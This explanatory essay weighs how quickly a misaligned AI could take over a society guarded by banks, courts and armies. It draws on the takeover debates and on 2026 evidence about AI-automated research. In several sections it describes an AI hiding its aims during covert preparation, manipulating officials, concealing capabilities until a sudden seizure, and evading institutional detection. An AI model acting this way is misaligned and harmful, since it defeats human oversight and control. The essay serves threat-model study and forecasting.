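# How quickly an AI could take over a society whose institutions protect its resources

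## What a fast AI takeover is and why some think institutions rule it out

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which one or more artificial intelligence (AI) systems gain control over a society's main decisions and resources, and people can no longer reverse it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought, describes the worry that sufficiently advanced AI might be "misaligned with and able to overpower humanity". A misaligned AI has goals that conflict with what people want.

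Writers who take the possibility of an AI takeover seriously disagree about how quickly it could happen. Some think an AI far more capable than people could take over in days or months. Others reply that banks, courts, police forces and armies protect the resources it would need, and that things like power stations take time to build however fast the AI thinks.

### Three durations

People use "fast" for three different lengths of time, which causes much of the disagreement. Takeoff speed is how fast AI capability grows from roughly human level to far beyond it. Takeover speed is the time from an AI's first move towards control to the point where people can no longer reverse it. The final seizure is the last step of a takeover, which happens openly and may be short even when the preparation was long. In a military coup, for example, soldiers might occupy the ministries in one night after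 the plotters have spent a year recruiting officers.

To take over a society, an AI has to control or neutralise the society's critical resources: computing power, money, energy, factories, weapons and legal authority. Protective institutions guard these resources, including private ones such as banks, insurers and security teams, and public ones such as courts, police, regulators and armies.

Most resources have guards of both sorts. A delivery company keeps its van behind a locked gate and fits it with a tracker its insurer requires. The state records who owns the van, the police will look for it if it disappears, and a court will order whoever has it to give it back. A thief who gets past the gate and the tracker can drive off in a minute, but can't sell the van openly or insure it, and has to avoid the police and the courts for as long as they want to use it.

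### The case for speed

The idea of a fast AI takeover builds on an argument by the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses every intellectual activity of the cleverest human. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one again. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". The science fiction author Vernor Vinge quotes the passage at length in *Technological Singularity*, including Good's condition that people would have no need to invent anything further only if the machine were "docile enough" to explain how they could control it. Good thought it more likely than not that somebody would build one before the year 2000. That date has passed, but his argument doesn't depend on it. The argument is only about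 capability and doesn't show that a superior intellect would gain power over anything.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, linked the explosion to catastrophe in a book chapter, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008). Later that year he debated the matter with the economist Robin Hanson in a long series of blog posts, which the institute collected as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Yudkowsky held that an AI becomes able to keep improving itself at a certain point in its development, and that each improvement helps with the next until the system nears the limits of its hardware. The debaters called this jump "foom".

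The speed comes from electronics. In a 2011 debate, Yudkowsky compared a laptop's two billion cycles a second with the brain's roughly two hundred. A machine that did what a brain does a million times faster would get through a year of thinking in 31 seconds. Yet he had written in 2008 that a jump, or "foom", that took two years rather than days "will still carry the weight of the argument".

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the scenario its fullest form in the book *Superintelligence* (2014), and three chapters of it matter here. Chapter 4 is about takeoff speed. The researcher Katja Grace ran an online reading group on the book, and its instalment on this chapter, *Superintelligence 6*, lists Bostrom's three cases. A fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff likely and did not exclude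 a slow one. The reasoning runs through one equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort going into making the system smarter. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. If people supply a steady effort and recalcitrance stays the same, intelligence rises at a constant rate. Bostrom calls the point where the system begins to do most of the work of improving itself the crossover. After that, effort grows in proportion to intelligence, and growth becomes exponential, with a constant doubling time. If recalcitrance falls as well, each doubling takes less time than the one before. If it rises quickly enough, greater intelligence no longer speeds up growth.

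Grace rewrote this as a ten-step argument and did not think it held. She thought it was weakest on the period before the crossover, and used Google as an example. Suppose the company's staff spend a couple of minutes a day on web searches, about 0.5% of their working time. A search engine that is 10% faster saves them 0.05% of their time, so the next improvement comes about 1.0005 times as fast. Feedback that small takes a very long time to have a noticeable effect. But the feedback is larger when a product does more of the work of improving itself, and an AI that carries out AI research does a far larger share of that work than a search engine does.

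In Chapter 5, Bostrom turns from an AI's capability to its power. He defines a "decisive strategic advantage" as technological and other advantages great enough for "complete world domination" (quoted in Barrett and Baum, 2016, *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*). Takeoff speed affects whether the leading project can gain this advantage before its rivals catch up. *Superintelligence 7* (Katja Grace, 2014) reports that in the historical technology races Bostrom looked at, the leader was usually a few months to a few years ahead of the next project. The leader can therefore finish a takeoff lasting days before the runner-up has begun, but several projects advance together if takeoff lasts decades.

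In chapter 6 Bostrom describes the takeover itself. *Superintelligence 8*, from the same reading group, gives the six abilities that Bostrom calls superpowers: improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and earning money. An ability counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds what the rest of civilisation can muster. The scenario has four phases:

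- pre-criticality, in which human researchers still do most of the work on the system;
- recursive self-improvement, in which the system does most of it;
- covert preparation, in which the AI plans and hides its aims;
- overt implementation, in which it acts openly.

Bostrom's timescales of minutes, months and decades measure how long an AI's capabilities take to grow, and that growth ends before covert preparation starts. They don't include the time the AI then needs to prepare for overt implementation, the final seizure of power.

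The computer scientist Ernest Davis, reviewing Bostrom's book, objected to its inference from intelligence to power. Bostrom had pointed out that a small increase in brain size brought humans a spectacular gain in power. Davis answered that the much larger increase earlier in evolution had brought no such gain. A supercomputer may be to a human what an elephant is to a mouse, much bigger but not in charge of it. Davis's objection leaves open whether an AI could turn intelligence into power, but it means that anyone who claims so has to show how.

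### Why Hanson expected no single winner

Hanson agreed with Yudkowsky that machines would eventually do most mental work, but he doubted there would be what he calls a "local" explosion, in which one AI and a small team start with resources that are "tiny on a global scale" and overtake everyone else (quoted in Muehlhauser 2016, *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*).

Hanson opened the 2008 debate by imagining a company, UberTool, that uses its own tools to improve those tools and sells almost nothing until it can suddenly dominate most industries. He asked whether anyone would invest in it. The closest real case was the work of Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computers. His team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson thought this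 happened because useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users.

From this, Hanson listed factors that determine how far a winner gets ahead of the rest. Information leaks let competitors copy the winner. When firms buy from one another, suppliers share in the winner's gains. Governments may also step in against a firm that wins too much. Hanson noted that farming and industry spread with much less inequality between winners and losers than some earlier transitions in the history of life, which he attributed mainly to information leaking more easily.

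In the debate, Hanson also estimated that an AI growing from unimportant to world-conquering in a week would need to grow by more than twenty orders of magnitude, or some sixty doublings. It would have to double about every three hours, while the world economy takes well over a decade to double. Yudkowsky rejected the figure. He expected that it would take some years of work to bring an AI to the critical point, and that the AI would then grow by two to six orders of magnitude before it had nanotechnology (manufacturing with molecular precision) and grow further after that.

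Yudkowsky and Hanson both accepted that reliance on outside suppliers holds a newcomer back, but they disagreed about whether an AI would escape that reliance. Yudkowsky guessed that if somebody had sent a modern computer back to 1950, even the Soviet Union could not have used it to take over the world, because computing power depends on a supply chain of chip factories. He thought a self-copying nanofactory would be different, since it would contain its own supply chain. Hanson considered such self-sufficiency a persistent illusion among futurists, who imagine small independent units even though the economy keeps becoming more interdependent.

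Hanson has kept to this position. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he argues that most innovation comes from many small advances and a few larger ones, so AI is unlikely to arrive without much warning. He also estimated that human-level AI was at least a century away, which now looks far too long. His argument about small steps does not depend on that estimate, but the estimate is a reason to give his views on timing less weight.

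### The institutional objection

Hanson's case is mostly about competitors. Guards play a minor part in it, through anti-trust action. Yudkowsky, rather than Hanson, named the quantities that matter there: how well somebody monitors the leader, and how effective and fast enforcement is.

In a guest passage in Grace's post on chapter 5, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. A commenter replied that the team need not outproduce everyone, since it could steal instead of earning, and controlling a well-chosen part of the economy, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere, might be enough. Christiano answered that AI looks better suited to production than to war, which also takes heavy investment in people and equipment. He therefore thought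 a firm that came to dominate the economy was more likely to have its assets confiscated by force than to rob the world unpunished. But he added that a sophisticated AI might do reasonably well in open conflict against a completely unprepared world, and that a sudden, unexpected jump in capability would change his assessment.

Others have made similar predictions. During the 2008 debate, Carl Shulman, a guest contributor, doubted that any American or Chinese president who understood the stakes would leave such a project in private hands. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 8*, a reader worried about a trading AI accumulating trillions, and another replied that the world would close the stock markets permanently rather than allow it. These are confident guesses about how people would act, offered without evidence.

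Put together, the objection has five premises.

1. (Physical limits) To take over a society an AI must control or neutralise its critical resources, and most of these are material things in particular places.
2. (Institutions) Private and public bodies guard those resources, and the people in them can refuse, delay or undo a transfer.
3. (Institutions) These bodies would notice an attempt on the scale that a takeover needs, and would respond before it became irreversible.
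4. (Physical limits) An AI that tried to go round the guards by building its own factories, power supply and weapons would need experiments, materials and construction time that faster thinking cannot remove.
5. (Capability) No AI will be so far ahead of people, and of the AI systems working for them, that it can deceive, persuade or overpower enough of the guards at once.

Conclusion: an AI cannot take over a well-guarded society within days or months.

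The argument is sound in outline. An AI can take existing resources or build its own, and the premises rule out both as routes to a fast takeover. But the argument depends on the fifth premise, which Yudkowsky and Bostrom deny, so people overstate it when they claim, as they sometimes do, that institutions prevent a fast takeover whatever the AI's abilities. The conclusion also doesn't rule out a takeover that takes ten years.

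The premise that institutions would notice a takeover attempt and respond in time has the least support. Bostrom expected states to monitor or seize large AI projects, but he thought a small project that hid from the start would be hard to trace, and that officials might fail to see what was happening. An AI secretly preparing a takeover would also be trying to look harmless, so institutions might not see its preparations begin and would have less time to stop it.

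It may also be wrong to assume that people would all be on one side and the AI on the other. Grace's readers argued about Cortés and Pizarro, who each brought down an empire of millions with a few hundred men. Sceptics pointed to epidemics and to the many local people who joined the Spanish because they expected to gain. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, answered that an AI would have local help as well. Its takeover might look like a war between human factions, with the AI advising one of them. The Spanish conquests are poor evidence of how fast a takeover could happen, because smallpox contributed so much to them, but they are a reason not to assume that every army would defend against the AI.

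The premise about building has firmer support because it rests on how long physical work takes. In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, Govind Pimpale reports critics' argument that a new super-weapon may need large amounts of power and slow, expensive physical experiments, and may then fail when first used in the field. Some critics consider control of physical things the main obstacle. But it is an obstacle only for an AI that has to build, and an AI that could direct existing factories through the people who run them would avoid much of the delay.

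No fixed level of intelligence makes the capability premise true or false. A participant in the discussion of *contra collier on iabied*, a post about Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls taking over the world "a two-place function". They argue that across a wide range of superhuman ability, the outcome depends on how people choose to respond, alone or with other AI systems. That seems right, and it makes the objection a claim about particular societies at particular times.

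### Why takeoff speed does not settle takeover speed

An AI can go through a fast takeoff and still be a long way from control. The risk analysts Barrett and Baum drew the route to catastrophe as a fault tree, a diagram that nuclear engineers use to work out which failures must coincide to cause an accident. In their tree, catastrophe requires six conditions, including that somebody builds an AI able to improve itself to superintelligence and that containment fails. As long as containment holds, an AI that passes human level in an afternoon causes no catastrophe in the tree. Barrett and Baum count measures taken by the rest of society as a form of containment, but they left these out of the safeguards they modelled, so the model omits banks, courts and armies.

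Divided ownership can also keep a highly capable AI from gaining control. Grace points out that all the copies of an AI might together be far more capable than the rest of humanity and still have no strategic advantage, because different parties run them for different purposes. She calls this the usual outcome for a new technology.

For some years after 1945, only the United States had practical atomic weapons and the means to deliver them, but it did not use this lead to take control of the world. Pimpale recounts that senior officers urged a preventive war while the lead lasted, and that Eisenhower recoiled at the number of people it would kill. The Soviet Union then caught up. It is unclear whether an attack would have worked. One of Grace's readers noted that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory and most of its manufacturing in 1941 and 1942. An AI might not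 share Eisenhower's scruples, but the case shows that a country can have the stronger weapon and still be far from ruling the world.

A slow takeoff could still end in a fast seizure of power. Pimpale argues that today's language models suggest a takeoff of months to years, with several projects advancing together, which makes any one of them less likely to gain a decisive advantage. But slow growth also gives an AI years to prepare. Pimpale adds that some capabilities work only while they are secret, because opponents who knew of them would neutralise them. Anyone relying on such a capability has good reason to hide it until the last moment and then move quickly.

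Two hypothetical cases show the difference between a fast takeoff and a fast takeover. In the first, an AI goes from human level to far beyond it in a week, then spends six years acquiring factories and power stations before people lose the ability to stop it. In the second, capability grows over ten years, an AI spends the last four gaining a position of trust, and it then openly seizes control in two days. The second takeover is faster despite the slower takeoff, and only the second case would look sudden to someone following the news.

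An AI has to pass through five stages to get from a gain in ability to lasting rule. It needs the capability to plan and act at the required level. It needs knowledge, some of which comes only from experiments and from watching how people react. It needs access to money, computers, machines and people who will do what it asks. It needs control, so that the institutions guarding those resources obey it or can no longer stop it. Finally, it has to keep control while people try to take it back and machines wear out. These stages can overlap, so a takeover may take less time than all five added together, but it cannot take less time than the longest stage that begins after the AI's first move.

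## How quickly AI capability could grow

How soon a takeover could begin depends partly on how quickly AI capability grows. Researchers now use "intelligence explosion" to mean AI-driven research that speeds up AI progress so much that years of advances take months or less, which is more modest than Good's version. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes how this might happen. The computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio co-wrote it with, among others, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, two companies that are trying to automate their own research.

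### How AI research could feed on itself

AI improves through better hardware and better software. Software here means the data, algorithms, code and working methods used to build AI, including ways to train or run a model with less computation. Chan and colleagues concentrate on software because its feedback is fast. A company that finds a better training method can use the improved AI in its own laboratory almost at once, while a better chip takes years of manufacturing and construction.

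The loop has four steps:

1. AI systems take on a growing share of research tasks.
2. The company runs many copies of them, so its effective research workforce grows.
3. The larger workforce finds software improvements faster.
4. The improvements make the AI better at research or cheaper to run, so the same chips now support a larger or more skilled workforce, and the loop starts again.

AI could provide a very large research workforce. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone has enough computing power to generate about ten trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day. In one set of tests, models produced about 500,000 tokens on research tasks lasting up to eight hours. Dividing the first number by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, though the paper allows that the true figure could be ten times higher or lower. The leading companies now employ thousands. The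 estimate assumes that an expert-level AI would cost no more to run than today's systems, and it doesn't account for whether 20 million researchers could all find useful work.

Older technologies also help improve themselves. Engineers design new chips with computers built from old ones, but in such cases the tool does only a small part of the work, as with Grace's search engine.

Chan and colleagues name four frictions that slow the loop. First, research has diminishing returns, because good ideas get harder to find once researchers have used up the easy ones, and people working in parallel duplicate each other's efforts. Second, experiments need computing power, which better software doesn't create. Third, some tasks may be hard to automate, and people would have to keep doing those at human speed. Fourth, some steps take a long time no matter who does them, such as training one of the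 most advanced models, which can take three months or more.

### When progress speeds up and when it fades

Economists have a standard equation for diminishing returns. Let S be the level of AI software, for example how much a company can get out of a given amount of computing power, and let L be the amount of research labour. Then

growth rate of S = k × L^a × S^(−b)

where k is a constant. The growth rate is a percentage per year. The exponent a measures how much extra researchers help. If a is 1, twice as many researchers make software improve twice as fast, and if they get in each other's way a is smaller. The exponent b measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. If b is 1, the same researchers improve the software at half the previous percentage rate once it is twice as good.

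While the researchers are human, L grows only as fast as companies can hire. After full automation the researchers are software running on a fixed stock of chips. Software that is twice as efficient lets those chips run twice as many researchers, so L is proportional to S. Replacing L with S gives

growth rate of S ∝ S^(a − b)

Growth therefore speeds up as software improves if the ratio r = a/b is above 1, and slows down if it is below 1. This ratio, called the returns to research effort, is the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles.

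Each doubling of S takes 2^(b − a) times as long as the one before. If a is 1, then b is 1/r, and this factor is 2^(1/r − 1). At r = 1.4 the factor is about 0.82, so each doubling takes 18% less time than the last. At r = 0.8 it is about 1.19, so each doubling takes 19% longer. The table shows the results if the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the recent figure for training efficiency that Chan and colleagues use.

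| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for ten doublings (a gain of about 1,000 times) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 21 months | 9.2 years |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 4.5 months | 3.8 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 7 weeks | 2.4 years |
| 1.4 | 0.82 | 23 days | 1.8 years |
| 1.9 | 0.72 | 7 days | 1.3 years |

Even at r = 0.8, the software becomes a thousand times more efficient, but this takes nine years, with each step slower than the last, so people have far more time to notice and respond. And r can't stay above 1 forever, because software will eventually approach physical and computational limits, though nobody knows how far away those are.

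### Estimates of r

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (2025), estimated r from the history of three areas of AI research. They measured research labour by the number of different authors who had published in each area. Their central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9, all values at which progress accelerates. But the 90% intervals, which Chan and colleagues report, are wide: 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71, and 1.07 to 3.21. Two of the three include values at which progress fades.

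Averaging the three areas gives a = 1.40 and b = 1.01, so r is again about 1.4. But because a is larger than 1, the doublings shorten faster than in the table, with each taking 76% as long as the last. The pace of progress rises tenfold after about eight and a half doublings, which Chan and colleagues round up to nine. Nine doublings take about 17 months. A year's progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. If a were 1 and r still 1.4, the tenfold speed-up would take nearly two years. So whether progress accelerates depends on r, but how soon it speeds up depends on the individual values of a and b.

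The same arithmetic stops being believable soon afterwards. Because each doubling is shorter than the last, infinitely many would fit into about 19 months, at which point the software would be infinitely good. Chan and colleagues accept that the equation breaks down there, since researchers must solve some problems in sequence and chips run only so fast. Economists have checked models of this kind against growth of a few per cent a year, so the first few doublings are more credible than the later ones.

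The historical estimates of r may be too high. They come from a period when companies were adding computing power very quickly, and some software improvements only pay off at large scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, gives much larger gains to a company with a lot of computing power than to one with little. Some of the progress that these estimates credit to researchers may therefore have come from the added chips. The estimates could also be too low, because most of them leave out the large improvements made after a model's main training.

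*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a lower estimate of the return to research, about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been growing about threefold a year. Its measure of effort includes computing power as well as people, and the return to labour alone would be lower. An r somewhat above 1 is a reasonable guess, but a true value of 0.8 would not be surprising.

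### Whether computing power holds research back

The equation leaves out the computing power that experiments need. A team short of chips might compensate by designing its experiments more carefully, or by testing ideas on small models and extrapolating. Or it might find that an idea has to work in a big model before anyone can rely on it. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to find out which is closer to the truth in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*

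Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If σ is above 1, a growing workforce can make up for a fixed supply of computing power. If σ is below 1, the supply of computing power caps research effort, however many automated researchers a company runs. An explosion through software alone would then require ideas to get easier to find as software improves (a negative b). They think this is implausible because a constant number of human researchers could then have produced an explosion without AI.

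The data consist of 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that time, computing power became much cheaper relative to salaries, and the laboratories used far more of it per employee. Firms behave this way when they can easily substitute computing power for employees, and the first model's estimate of σ is 2.58.

The second model is based on the number of experiments a laboratory can run at close to the size of its largest AI models. Those AI models grew so fast that these experiments became more expensive relative to salaries, even as computing power got cheaper. The model's estimate of σ is −0.10. In theory σ cannot be negative, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra thinking achieves nothing without extra experiments.

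The same 27 observations therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on which kind of experiment matters. The data are also weak. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed that every laboratory in every year used a third as much for research as for training. An error in that fraction would distort their results only if the true fraction changed over time. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its 2024 research and development computing for experiments and 10% for final training runs.

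The more optimistic result is also fragile. When Whitfill and Wu calculated computing prices differently, the first model's estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, which is just below 1, though within the margin of error. That drop is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that its results are qualitatively similar across all checks.

Limited computing power remains one of the best reasons to doubt an explosion through software alone. It wouldn't stop progress, but would tie it to the supply of chips. Data may be another limit. According to Chan and colleagues, the supply of internet text is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress past 2028. In mathematics and coding, models can now learn from their own attempts because a computer can check the answers, but it is less clear what would replace human data in biology.

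### Tasks that stay human and steps that stay slow

If AI can do most research tasks but not all of them, people doing the rest hold everything up. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a formula for how much. Suppose AI can do a share α of the tasks, and computing power is unlimited. Research capacity then cannot exceed

L ÷ (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

where L is the human workforce and σ, still below 1, now measures how well extra work on one task makes up for too little work on another. With σ = 0.5, automating half the tasks raises capacity at most fourfold. Automating 90% raises it at most a hundredfold, and automating 99% at most ten-thousandfold. If σ is close to zero, so that every task is indispensable, 90% automation gives only a tenfold gain. Most of the possible speed-up therefore comes when AI learns the last few tasks, and an outsider who watched the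 share of automated work rise steadily could be surprised by how suddenly research took off.

Ordinary software companies already have a bottleneck of this sort. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used data on 300 million work events at 718 firms to compare firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. The tools raised coding productivity more than they raised output. With AI agents, the bottleneck was code review. Reviews took longer, a larger share of changes needed revision, and reviewers left more comments. AI that reviews code well would ease this bottleneck, but another task might then become the slowest.

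Long training runs are another problem for the forecasts above. At r = 1.4, the tenth doubling in the table takes 23 days, but a frontier training run can take three months. The table is therefore plausible only if companies can improve their models without training each one from scratch. They can already do some of this by training an existing model further or giving it better tools. More efficient methods also shorten the run needed to reach a given level of capability. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence on how much these methods can achieve.

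### What the laboratories measured in 2026

Companies now publish figures on how much of their research AI does. The most detailed come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports the headline figure, which is that AI agents completed 46% of the research tasks handed to them that would take a person two to four hours. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running trained models). Staff also choose which tasks to hand over, and if they keep back those they expect an agent to fail, the success rate on all research tasks of that length would be lower than 46%.

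OpenAI's research organisation logs 3.1 agent-workdays for every eight hours of human labour, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. In June, agents were still doing less work than people. But people still decide what needs doing, and eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the figure measures how much work they hand to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace.

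Chan and colleagues report that AI completed 1% of Anthropic's research and development work with only high-level human supervision in March 2026, and 26% in August. By May, AI was writing over 80% of the company's approved code. The gap between the two figures fits the bottleneck argument, since AI can write most of the code while people still direct or check most of the research.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure whether AI progress at Anthropic had sped up. *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes the 11-week investigation. On an index that combines many tests into a single score, Anthropic's best models gained about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 afterwards. METR estimated that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.9, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests gave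 estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

METR concluded that faster growth in the computing power used for training could not explain the change, but the public version of its report leaves out the evidence for this. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the extra speed by October 2026. Adding 80% of the extra 0.9 to the original speed of 1 gives a speed-up due to AI of about 1.7 times. METR's lowest and highest alternative figures give speed-ups of 1.1 and 2.5 times.

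A speed-up of 1.7 times is large, but it doesn't show that the loop can sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues calculated that for this to happen, each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a similar combined test score, must make research at least 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. If AI assistance went from useless to a fourfold speed-up over that range, as a survey of Anthropic's engineers would suggest, each point added about 9%, which is less than the required 15%.

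The fourfold figure is probably too high, which would put the feedback further below the threshold. But 9% is an average over the whole period, and recent points have probably added more than early ones. The threshold assumes that the return to research is exactly 1, and would fall to 11% if the return were 1.4. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback wasn't yet self-sustaining but was getting stronger. Their paper appeared in September, before METR's report.

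### Forecasts for 2027

In 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AIs automate AI research over the course of 2027. Early in 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that the group's forecast timelines had shortened only slightly.

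The forecasts changed sharply in November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They mean roughly an AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

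METR's report was the main cause of the change. In August, even the group's most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would speed up progress by 1.7 times by November. The new forecast draws on several methods. Extending the recent rate of progress in a straight line gives July or September 2027. Extrapolating from Anthropic's automation figures gives late 2027, and extrapolating from staff reports of their own productivity gives mid-2028. The group's own model, restricted to runs that match METR's estimate, gives February 2027.

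The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of them use data from the same company, and the figure of 1.7 includes METR's guess about how much of the speed-up AI caused. The forecasters also say they published in a hurry and may have made mistakes. Their forecast changed this much in three months, so it could change back. Still, the acceleration was larger than their own models had predicted, which makes full automation within a few years more likely than it looked in the summer.

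In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) thinks forecasts of AI capability rely too much on benchmarks. METR's widely used "time horizon" is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI can finish at a given success rate. Naam compared forecasts of this measure with internal results reported by OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, extrapolations from test scores predicted horizons 33 times longer than OpenAI reported and 41 times longer than Google reported. The *AI 2027* scenario predicted horizons more than 110 times longer than either company reported. OpenAI's horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than either forecast implied.

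That is a serious problem for forecasts that convert test scores into dates. It also casts some doubt on METR's estimate of the speed-up, because that estimate relies on an index of mostly tests with clear goals and checkable answers. It is less of a problem for forecasts based on how much work the companies have handed over.

### Thorstad's case against an explosion

The philosopher David Thorstad made the most sustained case on the other side in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), before most of this evidence existed. He argued that supporters of the hypothesis have not given enough evidence for an extraordinary claim, that self-improving AI will grow at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He added that ideas get harder to find, that a single slow step can hold up the whole process, that physical limits will eventually constrain growth,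 and that performance tends to rise much more slowly than the resources used.

Thorstad is right that ideas get harder to find, but this doesn't settle whether AI capability could explode. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom et al., 2020) found that keeping the number of transistors on a chip doubling at a steady rate took about 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in the early 1970s. This shows that b is greater than zero, but an explosion depends on whether b is greater than a. Transistor counts doubled about 21 times over that period, while research effort doubled only about four times, so r for chips was roughly 5. (The paper counts spending on equipment as well as people, so the figure for labour alone would be lower.) Chip progress didn't explode, because denser chips couldn't do the work of chip engineers. Automating AI research would remove that obstacle, since better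 AI would itself add to the research effort.

His point about performance holds up better. The Epoch index rises roughly with the logarithm of computing power, so each doubling adds about the same number of points. If software improvements work like extra computing power, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, one doubling is worth about 4.5 points. A thousandfold gain in software is about ten doublings, so it adds about 45 points, a little under three times the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. That would be a large gain for two years, but it sounds much less like infinity than "a thousand times better" does. Its practical effect is uncertain because a point on the index has no fixed practical value. Cunningham and colleagues note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

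Thorstad's case is strongest today on bottlenecks. Whitfill and Wu's second model, the delays in code review and the high failure rate of OpenAI's agents on complex inference coding all support it. Cunningham and colleagues add that AI may speed up only some parts of the work. If a piece of software already runs at half its maximum efficiency, research can at most double its speed. A company could then see a burst of progress that stops once AI has made the improvements it is good at finding.

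Physical limits are harder to use as an objection, since they might be a few doublings away or a great many. The objection that more evidence is needed is weaker than it was in 2024, because METR has since found a measurable acceleration and attributed most of it to AI. A fast takeover doesn't require growth to keep accelerating across many orders of magnitude, and Thorstad may well be right that it won't. A burst that packed five years of progress into one and then stopped could put an AI well ahead of the people guarding a society's resources.

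### Research output and control of resources

The laboratories' figures measure research output: tasks finished, code approved, and points gained on tests. An agent that completes a four-hour task uses its employer's chips and permissions that staff have given it, and it owns no more afterward than it did before, even if r is well above 1.

The capabilities that grow fastest may not be the ones a takeover needs most. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve AI algorithms, from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. They think the narrow ones are more likely to accelerate in the near term, mostly in areas like software, games and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. An AI could improve quickly in those areas and still be only moderately good at winning an official's trust or running a port. *Preparing for the Intelligence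 Explosion* predicts that AI will produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years, but also that fields that depend on slow or expensive experiments will lag.

Fast research would still put pressure on the institutions that guard resources, because they wouldn't speed up with it. A regulator might need a year to write a new rule. If AI progress were ten times as fast as it is now, systems would advance as much in that year as they now do in ten, so the rule would take effect on systems more advanced than those it was written for.

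## Experiments and approvals that faster thinking cannot skip

An AI sometimes has to wait for a test result, a machine part or an official's signature, however fast it thinks. How much this would slow a takeover depends on how much of the work consists of waiting and on whether a sufficiently capable AI could avoid some of those waits.

### How slow steps limit a fast project

Suppose a project takes time T when people do it, and thinking makes up a share p of that time. If AI does the thinking s times faster and every other step takes as long as before, the project takes

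T[(1 − p) + p/s]

Suppose a 24-month project consists of 9 months of thinking and 15 months of building, testing and approval, so the fraction spent thinking, p, is 0.375. If thinking becomes 100 times faster, the 9 months shrink to about three days and the project takes about 15.1 months. Thinking a million times faster would save only those three days more. The project can never go more than 1.6 times as fast, because the other 15 months remain.

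This is Amdahl's law, which computer engineers use to work out how much extra processors speed up a program. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the same formula to people working with AI agents and contrasts it with Gustafson's law, a later rule. Extra capacity that can't finish one job sooner can take on more jobs in the same time. An AI could run a hundred 15-month projects at once, making it more likely that at least one succeeds, but it would still wait about 15 months for the results.

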